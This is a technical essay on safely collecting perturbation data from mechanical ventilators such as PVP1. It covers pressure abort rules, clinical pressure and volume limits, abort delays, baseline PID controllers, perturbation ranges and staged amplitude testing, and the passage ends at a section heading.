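The controller and the pressure override also share a sensor. If it reads 5 cmH2O too low, the controller will hold the reading at 30 while the true pressure is 35, and the override will not detect the excess because it uses the same reading. A second sensor would help. PVP notes that the flow sensor's housing has an unused port that could serve as a backup pressure measurement, and the sensor board has a spare slot. The software could then abort whenever the two readings differed by more than, say, 3 cmH2O, although both would still pass through the same computer.

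The relief valve works without the sensor or the computer. It matters a great deal on this machine because the gas reaches the inlet valve at 50 PSI, about 3,500 cmH2O. If the inlet valve sticks open while the outlet valve is closed, the lung's own pressure will not stop the flow.

However, the relief valve only begins to open at its rated 1 PSI, and the pressure may climb further if gas arrives faster than the partly open valve can release it. The valve also doesn't limit volume in a compliant lung, since a lung with C = 50 would take in more than three litres before the valve opened. So PVP1 has an independent backup against excess pressure but none against excess volume. Ventilators that squeeze a bag or drive a piston have a natural volume limit, because one stroke can't deliver more gas than the bag or cylinder holds.

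Other designs set the relief valve lower. *Simple PSV Ventilator Pneumatic Components* (Dally, 2020), a drawing for a ventilator at Stanford, specifies 0.5 PSI, about 35 cmH2O. In *Robust, maintainable, emergency invasive mechanical ventilator* (2022), Fonte, Martinho and colleagues chose 45 cmH2O. They tested the valve by pressing the test lung flat with a weight, releasing it and letting the machine refill it, and they recorded that the pressure stayed at or below 45 cmH2O. PVP1 needs a higher setting because it is a general-purpose ventilator whose safety hardware, according to LaChance and colleagues, is meant to allow peak pressures of up to 60 cmH2O. A team exploring only up to 35 cmH2O could fit a lower valve during the experiment.

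Before exploration starts, every layer needs a test like the one with the weight, because an untested layer may already have failed. An engineer can pull off a tube, block the outlet, feed the software a false pressure reading and freeze the program, checking each time that the machine reaches its safe state.

### What limits would protect a patient

Suo and colleagues say their overrides exist to prevent damage to the ventilator or injury to the operator. The overrides were not meant to protect lungs, and a comparison with clinical limits shows that they fall far short of doing so.

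The best-known evidence comes from the large ARDS trial that de Prost and colleagues cite, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (ARDS Network, 2000). It randomly assigned 861 patients with ARDS or a milder form of acute lung injury to smaller or larger breaths. The two groups also had different limits on plateau pressure, the airway pressure after a half-second pause at the end of breathing in. Doctors set the volume per kilogram of predicted body weight, which they calculate from height and sex because lung size depends much more on height than on weight. The volumes in the table are for a predicted weight of 70 kg.

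| | Pressure limit (cmH2O) | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, smaller breaths | 30, plateau | 420 mL (6 mL/kg) |
| Trial, larger breaths | 50, plateau | 840 mL (12 mL/kg) |
| Suo and colleagues' overrides | 70, at any moment | 1,200 mL (17 mL/kg) |

The overrides permit more than even the trial's larger breaths, which had a mortality of 39.8%, compared with 31.0% for the smaller ones. Overrides would be expected to be higher than the trial's volumes, since they are emergency limits and the volumes are starting settings. But plateau pressures over the first three days averaged only 33 cmH2O with the larger breaths and 25 cmH2O with the smaller ones, so sustained ventilation can evidently do harm at pressures well below 70 cmH2O.

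Guidelines still use these limits. *An Update on Management of Adult Patients with Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Qadir, Sahetya and colleagues, 2024) keeps the American Thoracic Society's recommendation of a tidal volume of 4–8 mL/kg and a plateau pressure below 30 cmH2O. For ARDS caused by sepsis, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends 6 mL/kg and a plateau pressure of at most 30 cmH2O, both based on high-certainty evidence. For patients with sepsis and respiratory failure but no ARDS, it suggests 6–8 mL/kg, based on low-certainty evidence.

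A team that needs a pressure limit for experiments on patients could reasonably start from 30 cmH2O, because that limit has the best evidence behind it. However, the trial compared treatments given over days and changed volume and pressure together, so it does not show the pressure at which a single breath causes injury.

During inflation, the airway reading includes R × flow as well as the pressure in the lung. With R = 20 and a flow of 1 litre per second, an airway reading of 40 means that the lung is at 20, so an abort rule that compared the raw reading with the limit of 30 would stop a harmless breath. The software could subtract its estimate of R × flow, but if it overestimated the resistance, it would underestimate the pressure in the lung and could let a harmful breath continue. The raw reading overstates the pressure in the lung, so it is the safer choice when resistance is uncertain.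 This holds only if the patient makes no effort, because a patient who is breathing in stretches the lung further without raising the airway pressure.

The lower limit needs to change too. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests higher rather than lower PEEP in moderate to severe ARDS. If a doctor prescribes a PEEP of 12, a fixed limit of 5 would let the pressure fall by more than half without triggering an abort. For a patient, the limit should be the prescribed PEEP minus an allowance for sensor error.

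### How far below the limit an abort must sit

An abort takes time, and the lung keeps filling until the valve has closed. If gas enters at a steady flow, the elastic pressure (volume / C, the part that stretches the lung) rises at a rate of

flow / C

At a flow of 1 litre (1,000 mL) per second and C = 10, the pressure rises by 100 cmH2O per second. A delay of 40 ms therefore adds 4 cmH2O, and a delay of 500 ms adds 50. With C = 50, the same delays add 0.8 and 10. Assuming a steady flow is realistic for an inlet valve that is stuck open, because a rise of 50 cmH2O in the lung barely reduces the flow from a supply at 3,500.

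The abort setting must leave room for this rise and for sensor error:

highest abort setting = harm limit − (maximum flow / lowest compliance) × total delay − sensor error

Take a harm limit of 30 cmH2O, a maximum flow of 1 litre per second and a sensor error of 3 cmH2O:

| Compliance (mL/cmH2O) | Rise in 40 ms | Highest abort setting | Rise in 500 ms | Highest abort setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
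| 10 | 4 | 23 | 50 | None |
| 20 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 26.2 | 10 | 17 |

With a 500 ms delay, no abort setting protects the stiffest lung, because it would have to trip at −23 cmH2O. The setting for C = 20 is also useless, since it lies below PEEP and would stop every breath before it began.

LaChance and colleagues report that the PVP1 ventilator's high-pressure alarm detects and responds to excess pressure within 500 ms. The performance standard allows two breath cycles, or six seconds at 20 breaths a minute. That may be adequate for a ventilator running a familiar controller, where a dangerous rise in pressure usually comes from something like a blocked tube, but it is far too slow for a machine that is deliberately trying unfamiliar valve commands.

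The total delay includes more than the sampling period. If the pressure crosses the limit just after a sample, the software may not detect this for a full period. It then has to compute a response, the valve has to move, and compressed gas in the tubing may continue into the lung. A team should measure the total delay by causing a sudden rise in pressure and timing how long the flow takes to stop. It should use the longest time measured, not the average.

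The abort setting must also be higher than the target pressure plus normal overshoot. In the table, the abort for a lung with C = 10 must be set at 23 or lower even with the short delay, so the ventilator could not aim for a PIP of 25. One remedy is to clip the commands more tightly as the pressure approaches the limit. If the flow near the top of the breath cannot exceed 0.25 litres per second, the pressure rises by 1 cmH2O instead of 4 during a 40 ms delay, and the abort can be set at 26. The clip and the abort rule should therefore be designed together. Safety filters go further by predicting the result of each command before the valve receives it.

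If the patient's compliance is unknown, the team must use the lowest plausible value in the formula, which can make the limit very restrictive in the first experiments. The team can relax the limit after using ordinary breaths to measure compliance, but must tighten it again if the lung gets stiffer.

### The safe state depends on the device

A test lung is in a safe state when the inlet is closed and the outlet is open. The pressure then falls to PEEP, and the lung can stay there until somebody finds the fault.

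The same state is safe for a sedated patient for only a short time, because the ventilator delivers no breaths. The valves still protect the lung from over-inflation, and the PEEP valve keeps it from emptying completely. PVP1 has a one-way valve through which a patient can draw in room air if the system fails, but this doesn't help a patient who makes no breathing effort. An abort rule for patients therefore has to include a way to resume breathing and a time limit for doing so.

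The right response to an abort depends on the fault. If a perturbation (a deliberate random change to the command) has pushed the pressure too high and the sensors are working, the machine can let the lung empty to PEEP and resume with the baseline controller. If the pressure sensor has failed, the baseline controller is no safer than the experimental one, because it relies on the same reading. The patient needs a backup that does not use that sensor. If a tube has come off, no controller can help, and the machine has to sound an alarm so that somebody reconnects the tube. Closing the inlet valve in the meantime achieves little.

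Fonte and colleagues built a ventilator that could serve as an independent backup. It uses mechanical pressure regulators and simple hard-wired electronics, with no computer. In its assisted mode, it starts a breath when the patient tries to inhale, and delivers 10 breaths a minute if the patient makes no effort. It also has an alarm for absent breathing or loss of power. It would track a waveform less accurately than a computer-controlled machine, but a fallback only has to keep the patient breathing until staff arrive. The design is useful but not yet proven, since Fonte and colleagues have tested it only on one pig for an hour and on one of themselves for about a minute.

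Other devices have different safe states. Stopping an insulin pump protects against dangerously low blood sugar, and most patients can tolerate a short interruption, but one that lasts for hours can become an emergency. Stopping a pump that delivers a drug to support blood pressure can be dangerous within minutes. Switching off a pacemaker could kill a patient who depends on it, so its fallback has to be a fixed, reliable rhythm. For each device, designers need to work out how long the body can manage without it and make sure the backup takes over well before then.

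### Limiting the total exposure

In a living lung, unlike in a test lung, a thousand breaths just below the limit might do much more harm than one, and no rule about peak values would prevent it.

Researchers often measure exposure over time using driving pressure or mechanical power. *Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation Strategies in ARDS* defines driving pressure as plateau pressure minus PEEP. Mechanical power is the energy the ventilator delivers to the respiratory system per minute. *Association of Time–Varying Intensity of Ventilation With Mortality in Patients With COVID−19* defines a cumulative dose as the area of the curve above a threshold, divided by the hours of exposure. The thresholds are 15 cmH2O for driving pressure and 17 joules per minute for mechanical power. A dose of 1 cmH2O means the patient's driving pressure was, on average, 1 cmH2O above the threshold.

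By this measure, even PVP1's routine test breath is strong. With a PIP of 30 and a PEEP of 5, the driving pressure approaches 25 if the lung has time to fill, giving a dose of nearly 10.

Very different pressure patterns can have the same average excess. If a patient's driving pressure is 12 cmH2O for an hour, except for one breath in ten that reaches 25, the pressure exceeds the threshold of 15 by 10 cmH2O for a tenth of the time, so the dose is 1. A second patient who spends the whole hour at 16 also has a dose of 1. The time above the threshold is 10% for the first patient and 100% for the second. Nobody knows which pattern is worse for a given lung, so a cautious team would limit the peak, the dose and the number of large breaths.

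The evidence that duration matters comes mostly from hospital records. *Impact of mechanical power on ICU mortality in ventilated critically ill patients* describes a study at one Spanish centre that extracted mechanical power every two minutes and tested whether the total hours above a cut-off were associated with death. *Visualizing the dynamic mechanical power and time burden of mechanical ventilation patients* reports that both the intensity and the duration of exposure were associated with mortality, and that even low power appeared to carry more risk as ventilation went on. These associations may arise partly because sicker patients need stronger ventilation for longer.

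Such studies also don't provide a ready-made limit for exploration. The COVID-19 study used at most 13 measurements per patient, taken eight hours apart. Even a reading every two minutes would miss most individual breaths, and a perturbation might last only half a second. An exploring ventilator would therefore have to calculate the dose from every breath. It would also have to compare that dose with what the baseline controller would have delivered, because a patient with stiff lungs may exceed the threshold under ordinary care. The team could then limit the total extra dose and end the session when it reaches that limit.

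The team should also cap the number of aborts. Each one means the lung came close to a limit and, in a patient, that breathing was briefly interrupted. If several occur within an hour, the assumed compliance or delay is probably wrong, and the team should stop and find the cause before restarting the machine.

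## Choosing a baseline controller and perturbing it

Once the abort rules work, a team has to decide which commands to send. *VentAgent* (2026), which concerns the slow task of choosing ventilator settings, compares simulated data from two opposite approaches. One draws actions at random within safety bounds, and the results often make little clinical sense. The other follows a standard clinical protocol, which the paper calls "safe but rigid". Suo and colleagues took a middle course by letting a baseline controller run the ventilator and perturbing its commands.

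### What makes a baseline "known safe"

For each lung setting, Suo and colleagues started from a PID controller they described as known good. They wrote in 2022 that PID control can ring but performs well enough to serve as a baseline for generating data.

A controller is known to be safe only on a particular machine, with particular lungs and target pressures. The longest test of the PVP1 ventilator ran for more than 70,000 breaths without a failure, all with the same lung setting (R = 20, C = 20) and the same target. When a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough 95% upper limit on the failure rate, here about 1 in 23,000 breaths. This limit does not carry over to a stiffer lung, because the test did not include one.

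Results on other lungs were worse. LaChance and colleagues found the largest error at R = 50, where the peak pressure missed its target by 9%. On a child-sized test lung with R = 25 and C = 10, the peaks averaged 21.5 cmH2O against a target of 20, and the lung filled rather slowly. They suspect the value of I was too large for this lung. A large I helps to avoid ringing when the ventilator fills an adult lung quickly, so a setting that was cautious for an adult lung worked poorly for the child-sized one.

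Mathematical analysis can provide a different kind of evidence. Hoffmann (2011) designed controllers for a new ventilator with a method that guarantees robust stability, which means the pressure will not swing out of control for any system within a stated distance of the model. The guarantee covers lungs that nobody has tested, but only if they fall within that distance. A stable controller can still overshoot badly before it settles.

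Testing the baseline on ordinary breaths does not show that it can handle exploration, because perturbations push the lung into conditions that rarely occur under the baseline alone. Before adding random perturbations, a team should disturb the baseline deliberately, for example by opening the valve slightly for a fraction of a second, and check that the pressure returns to the target without oscillating. The team should do this on the stiffest and the most compliant lungs in the planned experiment, and at the highest target pressure.

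Suo and colleagues knew the test lung's R and C, so they could choose a separate baseline for each setting. A clinical team would not know these values for a patient, so its baseline has to be safe across the whole plausible range.

### The grid search

Suo and colleagues ran a grid search to find the PID controller that tracked best on each lung setting. They tried every pairing of 20 values of P with the same 20 values of I (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then 2 to 10 in steps of 1). They tested each pair on six target waveforms, with a PIP of 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 cmH2O, for a total of 20 × 20 × 6 = 2,400 runs per lung setting. A run lasted about nine seconds, or three breaths, so one ventilator would need about six hours per setting.

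The last version of the paper also lists 20 values of D in the search but still gives the total as 2,400 runs. A full search over P, I and D would take 48,000. Since D is zero in every winning controller, the search probably covered only P and I.

The score was the average absolute gap between measured and target pressure, excluding the first breath of each run. Overshoot and undershoot counted equally because Suo and colleagues did not want to over-penalise breaths that fell short of the target. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing controllers but unhelpful for choosing a safe baseline. A controller that is 10 cmH2O above the target for a tenth of the breath and exactly on it for the rest gets the same score as one that stays 1 cmH2O below the target throughout, but the second is the better baseline. A team choosing a baseline should therefore also rank the candidates by their highest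 pressure.

The search also gave little evidence about rare failures. It tested each pair of gains (the values of P and I) in six runs, or 18 breaths. Even if all 18 went well, the failure rate could be around 15%. A grid search is a good way to find candidates, but the chosen pair then needs a much longer run.

Tuning the baseline controller is also a form of exploration, because it involves running controllers that perform badly. When Suo and colleagues raised the gains beyond 10, performance quickly got worse because the faster pressure rise caused overshoot and ringing. This was acceptable on a test lung with abort rules. Where overshoot could do harm, a team should start with low gains, raise them one at a time, and stop when the peak pressure starts to climb.

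### Why a gentler controller may suit exploration

The baselines that Suo and colleagues used for exploration were not the best trackers:

| Lung (R, C) | Best tracker (P, I) | Exploration baseline (P, I) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 10, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| 5, 20 | 10, 10 | 1, 3 |
| 5, 50 | 10, 10 | 2, 4 |
| 20, 10 | 8, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| 20, 20 | 5, 10 | 0, 3 |
| 20, 50 | 5, 10 | 0, 4 |

D is zero throughout. In every row, P is much lower in the exploration baseline. I is lower too, except for the lung with R = 5 and C = 10, where it rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

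A low P probably helps because it leaves room for the perturbation. The valve command runs from 0 (closed) to 100 (fully open). Suppose the pressure is 5 cmH2O and the target jumps to 30. With P = 10, the proportional part alone is 10 × 25 = 250, so the valve opens fully and adding another 50 changes nothing. With P = 1, it is 25, which leaves plenty of room. With P = 10, the valve stays fully open whenever the pressure is more than 10 cmH2O below the target, which covers much of the rise.

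A strong controller also cancels most of the pressure change that the engineers wanted to study. If a perturbation raises the pressure by 3 cmH2O, a controller with P = 10 lowers its command by 30, while one with P = 1 lowers it by only 3.

But a gentle controller gives less protection. It removes excess pressure slowly, so safety depends more on the limits on the perturbation. The two baselines with P = 0 are slower still because they respond only to accumulated error. With these baselines, even negative perturbations carry some risk, because error accumulates while the perturbation holds the pressure below the target, and the controller may then push the pressure above the target after the perturbation ends.

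Suo and colleagues (2022) report that they generated training data with a range of PID gains and added random deviations. The deviations were still necessary because a PID controller responds to errors in a fixed way once its gains are set.

### The protocol step by step

For each lung setting, Suo and colleagues collected data as follows:

1. Choose a safe PI controller as the baseline.
2. At each breath, pick one of two perturbations at random. The start-of-breath perturbation has a probability of 0.25 and the triangular pulse has a probability of 0.75.
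3. For a start-of-breath perturbation, draw a size at random and add it to the baseline's command as soon as the inhalation begins. Reduce the addition to zero in a straight line, over a time that is also drawn at random.
4. For a triangular pulse, draw a peak size and a time interval within the inhalation. Raise the addition from zero to the peak at the middle of the interval, then lower it to zero by the end.
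5. When the inhalation ends, switch to a fixed controller for breathing out.

The ranges depended on the lung:

| Lung (R, C) | Added at start of breath | Time to fade to zero (s) | Peak of triangular pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 50 to 100 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −20 to 40 |
| 5, 20 | 50 to 100 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −20 to 60 |
| 5, 50 | 75 to 100 | 1.0 to 1.5 | −20 to 60 |
| 20, 10 | 50 to 100 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −20 to 40 |
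| 20, 20 | 30 to 60 | 0.5 to 1.0 | −20 to 40 |
| 20, 50 | 70 to 100 | 1.0 to 1.5 | −20 to 40 |

On every lung, the triangular pulse started no earlier than 0.1 seconds and ended no later than 0.5 seconds, so it lasted at most 0.4 seconds. Negative peaks reduce the flow of gas. If every peak in the range was equally likely, a third of the pulses were negative where the range was −20 to 40, and a quarter where it was −20 to 60. The exploration therefore leaned towards giving too much gas. There are no ranges for R = 50, where the ventilator's own controller had performed worst.

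On the most compliant lungs, the start-of-breath perturbation could outlast the inhalation. *Ventilator pressure prediction using recurrent neural network* (Diao and Wang, 2024) describes a public dataset recorded with the same ventilator design and make of test lung. In that dataset, the ventilator pushes gas in for about one second of each three-second breath. If the study's breaths had the same timing, an addition of 90 that takes 1.5 seconds to fade would still be at 30 when the inhalation ended, so the baseline would never act alone in that breath.

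Suo and colleagues kept the exhalation controller fixed to ensure safety. They lost little, because PID's overshoot and ringing occur mainly during inhalation, which was all they wanted to model. The fixed controller also helped them treat each inhalation as an independent episode, reasoning that a long exhalation brings the lung close to its starting state.

That assumption holds better for some lungs than for others. With R = 5 and C = 10, the lung empties almost at once. With R = 20 and C = 50 (a time constant of 1.0 second), about 14% of the added gas remains after a two-second exhalation, so a large perturbation in one breath slightly raises the starting pressure of the next. With R = 50 and C = 50, about 45% would remain.

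### Why the changes come early and last

Suo and colleagues argue that exploration is safer and more valuable at the start of a breath than later. It is safer because the lung is near PEEP and has room to expand. An extra 100 mL in a lung with C = 20 raises its internal pressure by 5 cmH2O, which might take it from 5 to 10 early in the breath or from 30 to 35 near the end. Early exploration is more valuable because the ventilator is then driving the lung up to its target, and a wrong prediction at that stage spoils the predictions for the rest of the breath.

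The safety argument covers only the pressure inside the lung. With the valve fully open and passing 1.67 litres per second, R × flow adds 8 cmH2O to the airway pressure at R = 5, 33 at R = 20 and 83 at R = 50. On the most resistant lung, a full-size perturbation at the start would therefore trip the 70 cmH2O abort rule before the lung had taken in much gas.

Suo and colleagues say that the triangular pulse instead helps to reveal the delay between a command and its effect. Diao and Wang print a few rows from the public dataset that show this delay. On a lung with R = 20 and C = 50, the command jumps from almost zero to 18 at the second time step, when the pressure is 5.9 cmH2O. The pressure rises to 7.9 one step later and 11.7 the step after that. A pulse in the middle of the breath lets a model learn the same delay when the lung is already partly full.

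Both perturbations last for many time steps. Adding independent random noise to the command at every step would be simpler, but a lung would average most of it away. If the noise raises or lowers the flow by 0.1 litres per second, with equal chance, at each 30-millisecond step, then each step adds or removes 3 mL. After 13 steps (0.39 seconds), the net change is typically 3 × √13, or about 11 mL. A steady increase of the same size would add 39 mL. To match that, the noise would have to be 3.6 times as large, and the valve would have to jump sharply at every step.

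The same averaging makes independent noise safer than sustained pulses of the same size, since the noise seldom builds up into a large breath. The effect of a sustained pulse does build up, which makes the pulse more informative but also means its duration needs a limit as well as its size.

### A bounded command can still give a high pressure

The additions at the start of the breath are bounded but large, reaching 100, the top of the scale. In the rows from the public dataset, commands of 18 to 25 raised the airway pressure from 6 to 12 cmH2O in about a tenth of a second. For the same lung setting, Suo and colleagues added 70 to 100.

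How much gas a command lets in also depends on where the valve already is. Google's *Source code for deluca.envs.lung._balloon_lung* (2020), part of a simple lung simulator, contains a formula for a valve of this kind. It is a rough model, not a measurement of PVP1's valve, but it has a realistic shape:

| Command | Flow (the code's own units) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.71 |
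| 50 | 1.54 |
| 60 or more | 1.72 (the maximum) |

Adding 20 to a valve command of 20 multiplies the flow by 24, while adding 20 to a command of 60 does not change it. A team that limits only the command therefore does not know how much gas it has allowed, so it should measure how the valve's flow varies with the command before choosing a range.

Even a known flow does not determine the pressure, because the lung accumulates gas. The next table assumes that the valve is fully open and passes 1.67 litres per second, that the lung starts at a PEEP of 5, and that no feedback intervenes. It gives the time until the airway pressure reaches the abort limit of 70 cmH2O:

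| | C = 10 | C = 20 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 5 | 0.34 s | 0.68 s | 1.70 s |
| R = 20 | 0.19 s | 0.38 s | 0.95 s |

The same maximum command reaches the limit within a fifth of a second on one lung but would not reach it during a one-second inhalation on another. The study's ranges partly follow this pattern. The perturbation fades within 0.6 seconds at C = 10 but takes at least a second to fade at C = 50.

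The fading does not provide enough protection by itself. Take the largest start-of-breath perturbation for R = 20 and C = 10, an addition of 100 that fades over 0.6 seconds. Assume for simplicity that flow is proportional to the command, and leave out the baseline's own command. The airway pressure then peaks after 0.4 seconds at

5 (PEEP) + 11 (R × flow) + 44 (volume / C) = about 60 cmH2O

This is only 10 below the abort limit, and the baseline would normally be adding gas too. The smallest perturbation in the same range, 50 fading over 0.3 seconds, gives a peak of about 23.

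In practice, the baseline controller's feedback did much to limit the pressure. When the pressure is 60 and the target is 30, a controller with P = 1 subtracts 30 from the command. After 0.4 seconds the perturbation has faded from 100 to 33, so the proportional term alone almost closes the valve. The proportional term starts reducing the flow well before then, and the integral term reduces it further once the pressure has been too high for a while.

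This works only if the software adds the perturbation to the baseline's command before limiting the total to between 0 and 100. If it first raises a negative baseline command to zero and then adds the perturbation, the feedback cannot offset the perturbation at all. This mistake would be easy to make and hard to notice in ordinary breaths.

The pressure also stayed down because the valve cannot open beyond 100, each inhalation ends after about a second, and the fixed controller then lets the gas out. The abort rules and the relief valve were backups in case these limits failed. None of these safeguards guarantees a pressure that would be safe for a patient.

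Suo and colleagues plot the training data for one lung and point out that the commands cover a wide range while the pressures stay in a narrower "safe" range. This supports the idea that feedback limits how much the pressure varies. But that lung (R = 5, C = 50) is the most forgiving of the six, and its pressure would not reach 70 cmH2O within the breath even with the valve fully open, so the plot provides little evidence about the stiff lungs.

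The public dataset suggests that pressures sometimes went much higher. Diao and Wang report a maximum of 64.8 cmH2O in its training portion, compared with a median of 15.8 cmH2O during inhalation. That maximum is far above the highest target Suo and colleagues used, 35 cmH2O, and about 5 cmH2O below their abort limit. The dataset includes lungs with R = 50, and the peak could have come from a perturbation or a badly tuned controller. Either way, pressures in this kind of data did not always stay near the target.

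### How much pressure one pulse adds

The lung equation gives the effect of a single pulse. MIT (2020) used the same sum to predict the peak pressure of whole breaths on a test lung. For example, 500 mL delivered evenly over 0.9 seconds, with R = 20, C = 50 and a PEEP of 10, gives 10 + 11.1 + 10 = 31.1 cmH2O. For a perturbation, only the added flow and the added volume matter:

added pressure = R × added flow + added volume / C

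As an example, we use a triangular pulse that lasts 0.4 seconds and peaks at 0.2 litres per second, on a lung with R = 20. We assume for now that there is no feedback, so the baseline's own flow stays the same.

The pulse's volume is the area of the triangle, ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 litres, or 40 mL. Half of it, 20 mL, has gone in when the flow peaks at 0.2 seconds. Resistance then adds 20 × 0.2 = 4 cmH2O, and the extra volume adds 20 / 10 = 2 cmH2O if C = 10, or 20 / 50 = 0.4 cmH2O if C = 50. The totals are 6.0 and 4.4 cmH2O.

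The total pressure is highest at the peak of the flow, where it is 6.0 cmH2O for C = 10 and 4.4 cmH2O for C = 50. After the peak, the pressure from resistance falls at 20 cmH2O per second, while the pressure from volume rises at flow / C. For C = 10, that rise is 200 / 10 = 20 cmH2O per second at the peak and slower afterwards, so the total falls after the peak. For C = 50, the rise is already slower than the fall at the peak.

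A stiffer lung changes this. At C = 5, the pressure goes on rising after the flow has peaked:

| C (mL/cmH2O) | Added pressure when flow peaks | Highest added pressure | Added pressure when the pulse ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the pressure from the 40 mL that stays in the lung until exhalation. In a compliant lung, most of the added pressure comes from resistance and disappears when the added flow stops, but in a stiff lung, most of it remains and stretches the lung for the rest of the inhalation.

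Overlapping pulses add up, so if two of these pulses coincide, the maximum is 12.0 cmH2O at C = 10 and 8.8 cmH2O at C = 50. If the second starts just as the first ends, it starts from the pressure the first left behind, and the maxima are 10.0 and 5.2 cmH2O. Suo and colleagues allowed only one perturbation per breath, which rules out both cases.

Larger pulses add proportionally more pressure. If the valve were linear and passed 1.67 litres per second at a command of 100, a pulse of 40 would peak at 0.67 litres per second, 3.3 times the flow in the example. On the lung with R = 20 and C = 10, where 40 was the upper limit, that pulse would add 20 cmH2O, raising the pressure from a target of 35 to 55 cmH2O.

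Feedback reduces these figures if it acts quickly. Suppose each unit of command changes the flow by 0.01 litres per second, and the controller has only a proportional part. For the original pulse at R = 20 and C = 10, solving the lung equation with feedback gives:

| Controller | Highest added pressure, immediate feedback | With feedback 0.1 s late |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| P = 1 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
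| P = 10 | 1.5 | Growing swings |

With immediate feedback, the strong controller removes three-quarters of the pulse's effect. This would be very safe, but the data would show little of how the lung responds. With delayed feedback, the strong controller amplifies the pulse because it is always correcting an old pressure. The added pressure goes from +3.2 cmH2O at 0.3 seconds to −5.8 at 0.4 and +11.8 at 0.5. The gentle controller lets most of the pulse through in both cases and never amplifies it.

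The example exaggerates the danger. The controller that tracked best on this lung had P = 8 and evidently did not behave this way, so the real delay must have been shorter or the valve less responsive. The real valve's limits would also stop the swings from growing forever. The comparison still supports using a low P for exploration, because a team can work out the worst case for such a controller without knowing the exact delay.

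### Raising the amplitude in stages

The ranges that Suo and colleagues list suit their valve, baselines and test lungs. A team with a different device should start with small perturbations and increase them gradually.

The first step is to calculate how far the perturbation can raise the pressure. Suppose that, on a lung with C = 10, the target is 30 cmH2O, the abort limit is 50, the baseline overshoots by up to 2, the sensor may be wrong by 3, and the pressure rises by another 4 before an abort takes effect. That leaves 50 − 30 − 2 − 3 − 4 = 11 cmH2O for the perturbation.

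The team then converts this into a flow. A pulse peaking at 0.2 litres per second adds 6.0 cmH2O without feedback, so the highest permissible peak is about 0.37. The calculation leaves feedback out on purpose, because the limit should hold even if the feedback is late or fails. The stages might then be:

| Peak added flow (L/s) | Rise without feedback, C = 10 | Expected reading with P = 1, C = 10 | Reading with P = 1 if C is really 5 |
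|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.30 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.35 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The table assumes the same valve response and immediate feedback as before. If the lung is twice as stiff as the team believes, the readings with feedback almost exactly match its predictions without feedback. A team that compared the two would wrongly conclude that its model was correct. Without feedback, a pulse of 0.30 on that lung would add 13.5 cmH2O, which is more than the 11 available. The team therefore needs the prediction without feedback to set the limit, and the prediction with feedback to check the model against the readings.

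A workable procedure is:

1. Run the baseline alone at every planned target pressure, and record the highest pressure and how much it varies between breaths.
2. Measure the valve's curve and the total delay. Choose the stages by added flow, and convert each one into a command afterwards.
3. Begin with a pulse just large enough to see. On the child-sized test lung, the peak pressure varied by about 0.4 cmH2O between breaths, so a rise of 1 to 1.5 is a sensible start.
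4. Mix perturbed breaths with unperturbed ones, and take the difference between them as the measured rise. (Suo and colleagues' protocol perturbs every breath, which leaves nothing to compare with.)
5. Move up a stage only after a set number of perturbed breaths without trouble. After about 300, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such breaths would trip an abort. If every breath is perturbed, that takes 15 minutes at 20 breaths a minute, and twice as long if half of them are.
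6. Test the start-of-breath perturbation and the later pulse separately, and draw between them at random only when both have passed.

The team should stop raising the amplitude if any of the following happens:

- An abort rule trips.
- The measured rise exceeds the prediction with feedback by more than 25%, and by at least 1 cmH2O. In the table, this would expose the stiff lung at 0.20 litres per second, where the rise without feedback would be 9.0 and still within the limit.
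- The pressure swings above and below the target after the pulse has ended.
- The next breath starts well above PEEP, which means that the lung has not emptied.
- A larger command no longer produces a larger rise. The valve is then probably fully open, and raising the command further adds no information.
- The data already covers the commands that the new controller is likely to need.

After any of the first four, the team should go back to the previous stage and find the cause before continuing. If it only lowered the amplitude slightly and carried on, every later prediction would still use the wrong compliance or delay.

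The team has to repeat the sequence for each lung setting because the permissible pulse differs. With R = 20 and C = 50, the same 11 cmH2O would allow a peak of 0.5 litres per second. That pulse adds 100 mL, so on a compliant lung the team also needs to check the breath's total volume against the limit.

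## Checking that the perturbations are informative enough

Perturbations that pass every safety stage may still be too small, too brief or too similar to show how the lung responds. A team should check for this while the machines are still set up and calibrated, because collecting more data later means taking the risks of exploration again.

### What feedback hides

The difficulty already appears in a system with one measurement and one command:

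x' = a × x + b × u + w

Here x is how far the pressure is from its resting value, x' is the same quantity one step later, and u is the command. The number a sets how much of the deviation persists, b is how strongly the command acts on the pressure, and w is a random disturbance. Suppose the baseline controller always gives u = −k × x. Then

x' = (a − b × k) × x + w

The recordings determine a − bk, but not a and b separately. If b were larger by some amount and a were larger by k times that amount, the recordings would look the same. In the earlier made-up example, k was 1, and one model had a = 0.7 and b = 0.1 while the other had a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, so a − bk was 0.6 in both. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) describes the same ambiguity in systems with many measurements and commands.

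Running a second safe controller can distinguish the two models. With k = 2, one model predicts a − bk = 0.5 and the other predicts 0.3, so the recordings would now differ. This is one benefit of the range of PID gains that Suo and colleagues used.

Adding an independent random perturbation e to the command goes further. With u = −k × x + e,

x' = (a − b × k) × x + b × e + w

Part of the command now doesn't depend on the pressure, so we can estimate b from that part's effect on the next pressure. We can then add bk to a − bk to get a. Any error in b is multiplied by k when it enters a, so the value of a is harder to learn under a strong controller. This is another reason to explore around a gentle one.

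### How precisely the data determine b

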